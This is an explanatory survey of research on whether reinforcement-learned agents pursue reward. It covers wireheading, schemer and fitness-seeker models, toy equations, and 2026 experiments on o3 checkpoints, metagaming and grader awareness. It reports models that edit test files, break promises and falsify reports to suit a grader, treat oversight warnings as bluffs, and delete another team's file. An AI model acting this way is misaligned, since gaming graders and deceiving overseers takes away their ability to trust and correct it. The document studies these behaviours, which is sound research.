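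Bill Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens knows that it did so, and its model still contains no diamonds in the goal area. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model, but thinks that an agent with a poor model would have simpler problems first, such as harming itself by accident.

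Everitt and colleagues adopt this proposal and point out that the reward function also has to interpret the model correctly, which is harder. One model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the second. In a large neural network, nobody writes down what the numbers mean, and further training can change what they mean.

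Cohen thinks the whole approach fails. He argues that an agent with a fixed, known reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it can change, so tampering with it is a "phantom" problem. He sees tampering with the input as the real danger, and says that Everitt and colleagues' solution works only if designers can supply a perfect model of the world. That last claim seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model from observations. But designers would still need a reliable way to read facts about the real world from that model.

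### Which design would a capable agent resemble?

Everitt and colleagues study objectives that a designer chooses. Seth Herd, Steven Byrnes and Turner disagree about what an agent would pursue once reinforcement learning has shaped its planning.

Herd expects capable agents to resemble the standard agent. He accepts Turner's claim for model-free systems that only learn habits, but thinks nobody should worry much about those. In his view, a more dangerous system would predict the outcomes of its actions and choose the actions with the highest estimated total reward. Such a system optimises reward if its estimates are fairly accurate, and a smarter system will make more accurate estimates. He expects it to pursue reward even more than people do unless its designers take great care.

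This argument holds for a planner whose estimates remain accurate for plans it has never tried. In practice, a planner generally judges a complex plan with a learned value function, which can differ from the reward in the unfamiliar situations that inventive plans lead to (Byrnes, *Reward Function Design*, 2025).

Suppose the litter robot's value function gives 0.9 to a clean floor and 0 to pressing the button, which the robot has never done. Its planner can correctly predict what the button does and still choose to tidy. If the robot then presses the button by accident and receives a reward of 1, its value estimate for pressing moves part of the way towards 1. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate passes 0.9 after 22 accidental presses, and the planner then prefers the button. If the value function had instead learned a general rule such as "whatever leads to a press is good", it would rate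 the button highly from the start, and Herd would be right about that robot.

Byrnes thinks it is hard to tell in advance which of these a value function will learn. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, he says, the value function may assign value to completing the task, to the reward, or to both in different degrees. He would weaken Turner's claim that "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to say that it won't necessarily try. Like Turner, he relies on exploration being incomplete, since a robot with the foresight to avoid destroying itself could also avoid an experience that would change its goals.

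A critic replied that this works only if reward matches the task almost perfectly throughout training, since otherwise training will favour agents that aim to please their human judge. Byrnes agreed that this would happen if all else were equal, but said other features of the learning algorithm could still favour agents that care about the task.

Turner's agent, which leaves its reward button alone to protect its values, is like the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that foresees its own change and protects its current reward function. The drawback is that the same reasoning would also lead such an agent to avoid the user, and if it had learned to value rocks, it would keep collecting them. Byrnes thinks it would be good for agents to avoid taking over their own reward, but he is very unhappy that they might lock in their values before those values are what the programmers want.

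Whether an agent protects its values by avoiding reward depends on how training updates it. Byrnes considered an agent that likes raspberries but gets more reward for blueberries. If it learns continually from its own experience, eating blueberries may teach it to like them, so it should avoid them. But if training works more like evolution, keeping or discarding whole policies according to their total reward, the agent should eat the blueberries so that training keeps its policy, and with it the preference for raspberries. Turner's argument fits the first kind of training. In the second, an agent with other values would seek reward to protect them, and its behaviour during training might look just like a reward optimiser's.

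Herd comes closer to the other two when he concedes that an agent that wanted to give itself maximum reward indefinitely would have to plan a great deal to keep the reward coming. Its other motivations, such as any concern for people, would come into play along the way. When a commenter pressed him on tampering, he said he wasn't confident that his answer applied to the kinds of AI that people will build.

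### What people do

All sides use people as evidence, because people plan, learn from reward and know that some experiences would be intensely rewarding. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while their body lay in a laboratory. Most people say they would refuse to enter it. Many also avoid addictive drugs that they expect to enjoy.

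Turner thinks people refuse the machine because they judge it by what they care about now, such as their families, and life in the machine would do nothing for those things. Herd thinks people do optimise reward, but badly. When deciding, they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems. The suffering of the loved ones they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs all the machine's pleasures. He expects more rational and capable people to pursue reward more strictly, and cites wealthy hedonists who say they love new experiences.

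Both accounts predict that most people will refuse, so a refusal isn't evidence for either one over the other. Herd's account, unlike Turner's, implies that someone who thinks longer and estimates the rewards more accurately should become more willing to enter the machine. Herd offers no data on this. His account is also hard to refute, because he can attribute any refusal to a poor estimate.

Experiencing a reward directly seems to matter more than knowing about it. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep, and doctors have seen similar effects in patients with electrodes in their brains. People who try addictive drugs often become addicted too, although they may have wanted to avoid addiction as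 much as anyone else. This is what one would expect if the brain judges plans with learned values that change only when a reward arrives, as with the robot and its 22 accidental presses. It supports Turner's argument about agents that foresee the danger and stay away, but it also suggests that those agents may not stay safe if they try the reward, even by accident.

Cohen doubts that any of this tells us much about artificial agents, because reinforcement learning isn't the only source of human goals. Babies have instincts that nobody rewarded them for, and people feel attracted to others before they have any romantic experience. He suspects that evolution also gave people instincts against shortcuts to pleasure, such as the disgust most of us feel at the idea of chewing food and spitting it out when we're full. Turner assumes that people are reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. If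 Cohen is right, people's refusals may come from drives that a machine trained only on reward would lack.

The human evidence refutes the strongest version of Herd's claim, that any planner clever enough to see how to get more reward will do so, because many people see how and don't. But we can't infer from this how often an artificial planner would refuse, since that depends on what its value function learned before the planner discovered the button.

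## Does broader training favour policies that reason about reward?

The variety of a planner's training partly determines what it values by the time it discovers the button. In a 2022 essay, Turner raised the possibility that training on a broad range of tasks would favour computations about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to make this argument precise enough to check.

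### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the network that influence its actions. The litter robot might have the pattern "if there is litter in the middle of the view, grab it". A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes is reinforced. In principle, researchers could measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change.

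In this model, a *motivation* is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The result can be long-term power or just a closing bracket after every opening bracket. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network has separate parts for motives and beliefs.

They illustrate selection with a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's actions produce code, which passes or fails a set of tests and gets a score from a reward model. The two results add up to the reward for that *episode*, meaning one complete attempt at a task. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the patterns that produced the code, and so how much influence those patterns have in *deployment*, when developers put the agent to work. That influence can have further consequences, such as long-term power.

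To predict how well a motivation will do, one finds its target on the graph. A *reward-seeker* aims at reward, which is the cause of later influence. A *schemer* aims at a consequence of later influence, so it seeks reward during training as a means to that. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, which together produce high-scoring code. (Højmark and colleagues would count both reward-seekers and schemers as reward-seeking.)

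Suppose each task gives 1 point for passing its test and up to 1 point from the reward model. One test in ten is faulty, so correct code fails it. Code written specially for a faulty test passes, and the reward model doesn't penalise it.

| What drives the agent | Ordinary task | Task with a faulty test | Average | Offered high reward for obvious misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | Refuses |
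| Reward | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Accepts |
| Long-term power | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Refuses, to avoid being caught |
| A mixture of narrower drives | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Depends on the drives |

These tasks can't distinguish between the last three agents, but they favour all three over the agent the developers wanted. This is compatible with Turner's objection that selecting for reward needn't produce something that wants reward. The final column describes what Mallen and Shlegeris call an *honest test*, in which developers make a genuine offer of reward for bad behaviour. The test can distinguish the agents only if they believe the offer.

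A motivation can also be reinforced because its target shares a cause with reward. An agent that wants a high number in the training log will write high-scoring code as long as that is the only way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the number rises but training no longer reinforces the motivation.

Since several motivations tie, other factors must decide between them. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors *implicit priors*. A single goal that works everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Narrow drives need less computation to act on, which favours kludges. A schemer has to keep working out that reward serves its long-term goal, and if that reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, it may gradually disappear and leave a reward-seeker. There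 are many more long-term goals than kinds of reward-seeking, which some people see as a reason to expect schemers. A commenter replied that counting goals is uninformative without knowing which ones neural networks tend to learn.

When an agent meets an unfamiliar task, a kludge has no drive that fits it. If the agent nevertheless knows which actions would score well, training will strengthen whatever links that knowledge to its choices. Over many new tasks, this favours a general motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising each passage. They add that a general motivation might not develop, because developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one drive for each kind would be enough.

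### Fitness-seekers

In the Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that the case for reward-seekers supports a wider class of motivations equally well. A *fitness-seeker* pursues influence in deployment, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. Possible targets include reward on the current episode, the return that follows a single action (which is what policy gradient methods use to reinforce that action), and deployment itself, whatever the reward.

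When a language model receives one reward at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, so an agent that optimises the return of the whole episode behaves identically to one that optimises the return of its current action. If rewards arrive at several points, a late action gets no credit for earlier rewards, so the two agents can behave differently.

The pattern that PPO favours most may not be the one that collects the most reward, because PPO limits how far each round of updates can raise an action's probability. A pattern that produces rare, enormous returns might therefore gain less influence than one that reliably produces moderate returns, even if the first has the higher average return.

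Developers also select between models by running evaluations that play no part in training, then changing or discarding models that do badly. An agent that cares only about reward on the current episode would reveal this by accepting the offer in a test that honestly offers it reward, while an agent that cares about being deployed would refuse. Mallen worries that if developers keep retraining until the warning signs disappear, they may replace an obvious reward-seeker with a fitness-seeker or schemer that is harder to detect.

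The model's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. The order of events in training can matter as much as the rewards, because an agent that is caught and penalised for a trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Oliver Habryka commented that the model also leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on powerful AIs. Mallen later agreed, and said that reflection might even be the dominant cause of their motivations. An agent that thinks about its goals could move away from those that training selected. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen argues that fitness-seeking is especially unstable under reflection, because "reward" may mean little in deployment and an agent looking for a substitute could settle on a more ambitious goal.

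### A toy model of the competition

The behavioural selection model says which patterns can win, but not how quickly. *Physics of RL* (2026), an online post, proposes equations for that. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share that do, $s_R$ their average reward, and $s_L$ the average reward of the rest, which the post calls the *local skill*. Expected reward is

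$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L.$$

The policy sets $p$ through its log-odds $z$, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same one that slowed down the two-armed bandit. If a model reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand, and doing so raises its average reward by 0.3, the gradient is

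$$0.001 \times 0.999 \times 0.3 \approx 0.0003.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the same advantage would give 0.075, 250 times as much. With a learning rate of 1 and a constant gap, reward-seeking would need about 3,400 updates to grow from one attempt in a thousand to half of all attempts. It would need about 360 if it started at one in a hundred.

The gap won't stay constant, because the model is also getting better at the task. In the toy model, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it times a number called its *learnability*. Suppose the local skill starts at 0.5 with a learnability of 1, and the reward-seeking skill is 0.8. The model uses the local skill in nearly every attempt, so that skill reaches 0.8 after about seven updates and reward-seeking loses its advantage. By then the odds of reward-seeking have risen by less than a tenth of one per cent.

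If the reward-seeking skill stayed at 0.8, the local skill would have to improve about 1,200 times more slowly for reward-seeking to make up half of all attempts before the gap closed. Reward-seeking has a better chance if its skill improves quickly. We might expect this because, according to Redwood Research, a fitness-seeker that moves to a new task mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward, and can then work out how to behave.

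### How many environments would it take?

Training on many environments changes the race through *transfer*. If a model learns to think about the grader in one environment, it may do so more often in others. In the simplest version of the toy model, all $N$ environments are alike, and an update in one passes a fraction $c$ of itself to each of the rest. The habit then grows faster by a factor of

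$$1 + (N-1)\,c.$$

Suppose the habit of reward-seeking transfers with $c = 0.5$ and local skills don't transfer at all. Keeping the other figures from the example, and still holding the reward-seeking skill at 0.8, gives a critical number of environments above which reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts before local skill catches up:

| Starting share of attempts with reward-seeking | Speed-up needed | Critical number of environments |
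|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 123 | about 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,208 | about 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,031 | about 24,000 |

A habit that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments to emerge. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship, which is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. On this model, making reward-seeking rare at the start only delays it, because training on enough different environments can still bring it back.

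The post then simulates environments that differ from one another. Each has a random position in an abstract space, and transfer weakens with distance. Starting probabilities, skills and learnabilities are also random. With up to 10,000 environments arranged in three ways, the critical number rose at a similar rate as the starting probability fell. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulation adjusts the scale of each arrangement to keep them manageable.

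The simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, that it transfers at least as well as local skills, and that getting better at one doesn't improve the other. The last assumption works against reward-seeking. A model that thinks about its grader can presumably still use what it has learned about writing code, so its advantage might survive as the local skill improves. The post says that reward-seeking would win more easily if the simulations allowed for this.

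### Do only reward-seeking habits transfer?

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about transfer. A commenter on the post questioned this assumption by pointing out that arithmetic helps with a wide range of tasks and has nothing to do with reward. Careful reading, checking one's work and planning ahead are similar. In the toy model, everything other than reward-seeking is "local", but much of it may be general.

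Even slight transfer of task skill makes a large difference. If a thousandth of each update to local skill transfers to every other environment in the example above, local skill also improves faster as environments are added. The ratio between the two speeds approaches 500 but never exceeds it. A habit starting at one in a thousand requires a ratio of 1,208, so no number of environments would be enough.

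Ordinary reinforcement learning produces transferable task skills when training is varied. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on one set of tasks with PPO and a form of Q-learning, then moved them to another set. As the number of layouts, object assignments or topologies in the first set grew, the difference between the agents' success at the end of the first set and at the start of the second shrank towards zero. An agent can transfer in this way without representing a grader, so broad competence isn't evidence of reward-seeking. The experiment didn't compare the two kinds of transfer, a comparison the toy model needs.

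A policy could also earn full reward without any general skill. *Physics of RL* accepts that a look-up table of good actions for every training environment would be enough, and both branches of the toy model can reach a perfect score. Once the local skill reaches that score, the gradient towards reward-seeking is zero or negative. A large and varied set of tasks makes such a table harder to learn, but this again favours all general skills, including those that concern only the task.

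Reasoning about reward also takes computation, which the equations leave out. If it costs an amount $k$ of reward, for instance through a penalty on long answers, the gradient becomes

$$p(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L - k).$$

With $k = 0.02$, training starts to suppress reward-seeking once the local skill comes within 0.02 of it. A commenter who wanted the model to include a penalty pointed out that it could count for or against reward-seeking. If one general habit replaces hundreds of separate skills, it may take less capacity overall. If it only adds reasoning on top of skills the model needs anyway, further practice at the task is a better use of that capacity.

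### What counts as reasoning about reward?

Steven Byrnes objected that the post conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change or as a fixed fact about the world. His example was an AI with a reward function based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

| | Treats the grading process as changeable | Treats the grading process as fixed |
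|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Secretly prepares to seize control of its reward signal | Secretly prepares to force the user into endless exercise |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Stumbles on a little tampering, which training reinforces until it is routine | Stumbles on a little bullying, which training reinforces until it is routine |

The reply in the post was that the distinction was meant to separate acting in ways that happen to earn reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. That doesn't fully answer Byrnes. A planner in the top right cell may think hard about heart rates and steps without considering the grader. Its foresight should transfer very well between environments, yet the toy model would have to count it as local.

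The reply also conceded that a reward-seeker might behave just as its developers intended, for example by working out what a good grader would reward. The prediction about variety concerns how a model reasons, so even if it is right, a further argument is needed to show that the resulting behaviour is harmful.

### Starting points and ties

When two patterns earn the same reward, their starting probabilities can decide which one survives. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture of fixed component policies in which training changes only the weights. They prove that, with exact gradients, the weight of every component that earns less than the highest reward tends to zero. They also prove that if two of the highest-reward components start with unequal weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the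 smaller keeps growing.

They then built language models that approximate such mixtures. One model answered half the time as "Alice", who solved questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

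Another model combined twenty components, each of which answered only questions marked with one of three labels, out of six possible labels. Training on questions with three of the labels selected the one component that answered all three, and the model then refused every question with the other labels. More varied training ruled out the components that failed on the added tasks, but it couldn't favour a component that answered everything, because the mixture didn't contain one. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of the behavioural selection model. They built these mixtures deliberately, so the experiments don't show that ordinary language models are organised this way.

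Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) uses similar equations for a model that can solve 80% of tasks honestly but has a hack that always works. Suppose it begins by failing 90% of the time, solving tasks honestly 9% of the time and hacking 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.082 if an honest attempt earns 0.8 and a hack earns 1. The update to each option is its probability multiplied by its advantage over that average:

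$$\text{honest: } 0.09 \times 0.718 \approx 0.065 \qquad \text{hack: } 0.01 \times 0.918 \approx 0.009$$

The honest option grows about seven times as fast, although the hack earns more reward. The honest option can dominate for a long time, but the hack keeps its advantage of 0.2 and overtakes it if training continues long enough. With small batches of attempts, chance also matters, and some runs in the simulation learned the hack early from a starting point that would have delayed it under exact gradients. Geodesic studied a single task and left open the effect of training on many tasks.

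### What would tip the balance?

As training broadens, variety in what earns reward should matter more to the skill gap than variety in subject matter. Ten thousand coding problems don't create a gap if every grader rewards exactly what the instructions ask for, since a model can score perfectly by following the instructions. A hundred environments could create one if each grader had its own quirks and the environments contained clues about them. Likewise, in the bandit experiments, using past rewards helped a network only when the rewarded arm varied.

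A more capable model is better at working out what its grader rewards, which raises $s_R$, and better at the task, which raises $s_L$. With an accurate grader, the gap between the two closes as the model approaches a perfect score. If the grader is wrong on 5% of tasks, a gap of up to 0.05 remains however good the model becomes at the task. In the toy model, with a learning rate of 1, a gap of 0.05 would raise reward-seeking from one attempt in a thousand to half of all attempts in about 20,000 updates. Mallen and Shlegeris expect accurate rewards to become harder to provide as companies train on more difficult tasks. But if the grader's errors are of only a few kinds, a few narrow hacks can exploit them just as well, and the general habit of reasoning about reward loses its advantage again.

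Developers can reduce the gap by repairing graders. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to ask for whatever the grader rewards, so that a model that follows instructions can earn full reward. Making reward-seeking rarer before reinforcement learning begins would delay its spread, and each tenfold reduction would make the delay roughly ten times longer.

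The combined effect of these forces in practice depends on quantities that the toy model assumes. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring them in small language models. Researchers would build environments in which reasoning about the grader helps by a known amount, fine-tune a model to occasionally reason this way, and train it on each environment separately. They would then train it on growing sets of environments and check whether this reasoning needs a larger set to become dominant when it is initially rarer. The decisive measurement would compare how well reward-seeking and task skill transfer to environments outside the training set.

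## What have language models trained by reinforcement learning been found to do?

The toy models of reward-seeking depend on numbers that their inventors had to assume. In 2026, researchers began to measure reward-seeking in real language models, including *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different points in training.

When a model writes the code a user asked for and gets a high score from the grader, it may have been trying to help the user or to satisfy the grader. Its behaviour looks the same either way, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between the two explanations by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

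### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The choice is a matter of taste, which makes it useful for an experiment. Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, written as though OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to code with comprehensions. They then trained a model to predict this text, much as developers train a model on ordinary text before reinforcement learning. After this *synthetic document fine-tuning*, the model tends to treat the invented claim as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

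Capable models are suspicious of prompts that state the grader's preference, although stating it there would be simpler. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

Changing only a model's belief about what the grader rewards isn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and start using them for that reason. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions to please them.

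The documents therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define the *grader gap* as

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

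Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that follows users' preferences over the grader's. If the documents make the model use comprehensions more only because they mention them, both rates rise and the effect cancels out.

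When averaging over several features, the researchers compare log-odds instead of percentages, because a feature that already appears in 98% of answers has little room to rise. In log-odds, an increase from 98% to 99.5% is about as large as one from 50% to 80%, since each multiplies the odds by roughly four.

The procedure resembles the devaluation test for rats. The model learns something new about what earns reward without being rewarded for acting on it, and the other copy serves as a control. Fine-tuning alters the parameters, so this isn't quite a test of a frozen policy. Højmark and colleagues have to assume that fine-tuning changes little besides the intended beliefs, and they did not check this broadly on unrelated tasks.

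### Does the measurement find what it should?

The researchers first tested the method on models whose preferences they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, and training had weakened that preference without fully reversing it.

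These models are a fairly weak check, since a small amount of training on example transcripts may have taught them only surface patterns. Redwood Research supplied two models that are a better check, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

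| Model | Average grader gap before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over three opposing authorities. Redwood's separate impression was that the gpt-oss model adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which agrees with the measurement.

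The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why these models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. Gaming and reward-seeking are different, as Turner says, but here, training that rewarded gaming increased reward-seeking. The connection needn't hold for every model that games its tests, because a model could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without considering what a grader rewards.

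### The o3 checkpoints

OpenAI's o3 is a more important case because nobody had deliberately trained it to game tests. The four checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every combination of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law), three features of coding style, and a preference for or against the feature.

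Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the documents set against the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises. It was smaller on tasks involving ethical dilemmas and on more realistic programming exercises, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairings.

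The researchers then tested honesty, which matters more than coding style. In the promise test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
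|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and made a promise it had already decided to break. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

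The differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before fine-tuning, probably because they are all about honesty and promises. The late checkpoint stayed near its original rate after fine-tuning on the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, as one would expect if it had already learned this from its earlier training.

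Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. The flat results for the other authorities don't rule this out, because better absorption would magnify whatever preference for the grader a model already had. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations, and found none that adequately accounted for the change.

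The evidence of growth is limited to a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't learn what the documents said. Models often failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks, which may be why the growth was weaker there. The comparison also covers only a few authorities, and something else, such as OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does.

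Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to reward. The late checkpoint was highly sensitive to reward when it clearly understood what its developers wanted.

### Reasoning about what lies outside the task

The o3 checkpoints also reasoned openly about how they might be scored. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of this behaviour by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who call it *metagaming* and define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task presents. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, whether or not such tests exist.

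Metagaming increased over the same reinforcement learning run, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. A narrower kind, in which the model says that it is probably in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, though the run included no alignment tasks. The increase also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain it. The late checkpoint searched its files for a grader more often, and it used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it.

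In one test, the model learns that OpenAI won't deploy it if it scores above a threshold. Reasoning about evaluation increased markedly over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model seems to have thought about evaluation mainly when there was something to gain.

A model can metagame without seeking reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, it may think about its grader and then ignore it, or even act against it. In one alignment test, reasoning about reward increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it began. The counts of metagaming therefore show that the model was thinking about its grader, while the evidence linking those thoughts to its actions comes from the belief experiments.

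Researchers who studied the same checkpoints also built a toy environment in which the prompt asks for one kind of number, such as an even one, but a stray field next to it contains a hint that an odd number will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. Renaming the reward field made little difference. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. It sometimes still did so when the prompt explicitly stated that following the hint would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that people would review the reasoning behind every such answer, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

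The effect of safety training varied between tests. In a test where the model is asked to fix an impossible coding problem, metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples at the end of the capabilities run and 58.3% of samples from the released o3. In the test about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the large fall in the falsified-reports test means that the model had better reasons for behaving well or had only stopped writing its reasoning down.

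Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and include only reasoning the models put into words.

### Grader awareness that models don't put into words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 looks for such thoughts inside the network. Its main tool is a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates the network's internal activity at a given point into a short English description. These descriptions are sometimes wrong, so the researchers checked them against simpler probes, which measure how closely the activity resembles that produced by sentences about being graded.

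For each training episode in a coding environment, researchers translated the model's internal activity at 50 random points in its output into written descriptions. A second model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Most of this awareness was passive, meaning the model showed little more than a belief that something would grade its work. In some episodes it was exploitative, meaning the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in environments that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit, where another model scored the work. Both kinds increased during training, and the model rarely mentioned either. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

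To test whether this awareness affects what the model does, the researchers weakened the internal activity associated with being graded. Three of the model's habits that graders seemed to encourage became less common: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed instructions. The model's reward also fell. The Sokoban research provided the same kind of causal evidence for plans about boxes, whereas the internal representation here is about the grader.

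The interventions changed how the model presented its work much more than how it solved the problem, and Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company. In another experiment, the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways, and warns that results for the released model might differ.

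### How often do current models cheat?

Most public figures on "reward hacking" are rates of specification gaming. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Since all the leading developers use reinforcement learning, differences this large suggest that the choice of graders and the rest of the training strongly affect how often a model cheats.

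These rates are weak evidence about motives. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. It could have done that through carelessness, without trying to raise its score. A low rate is equally ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

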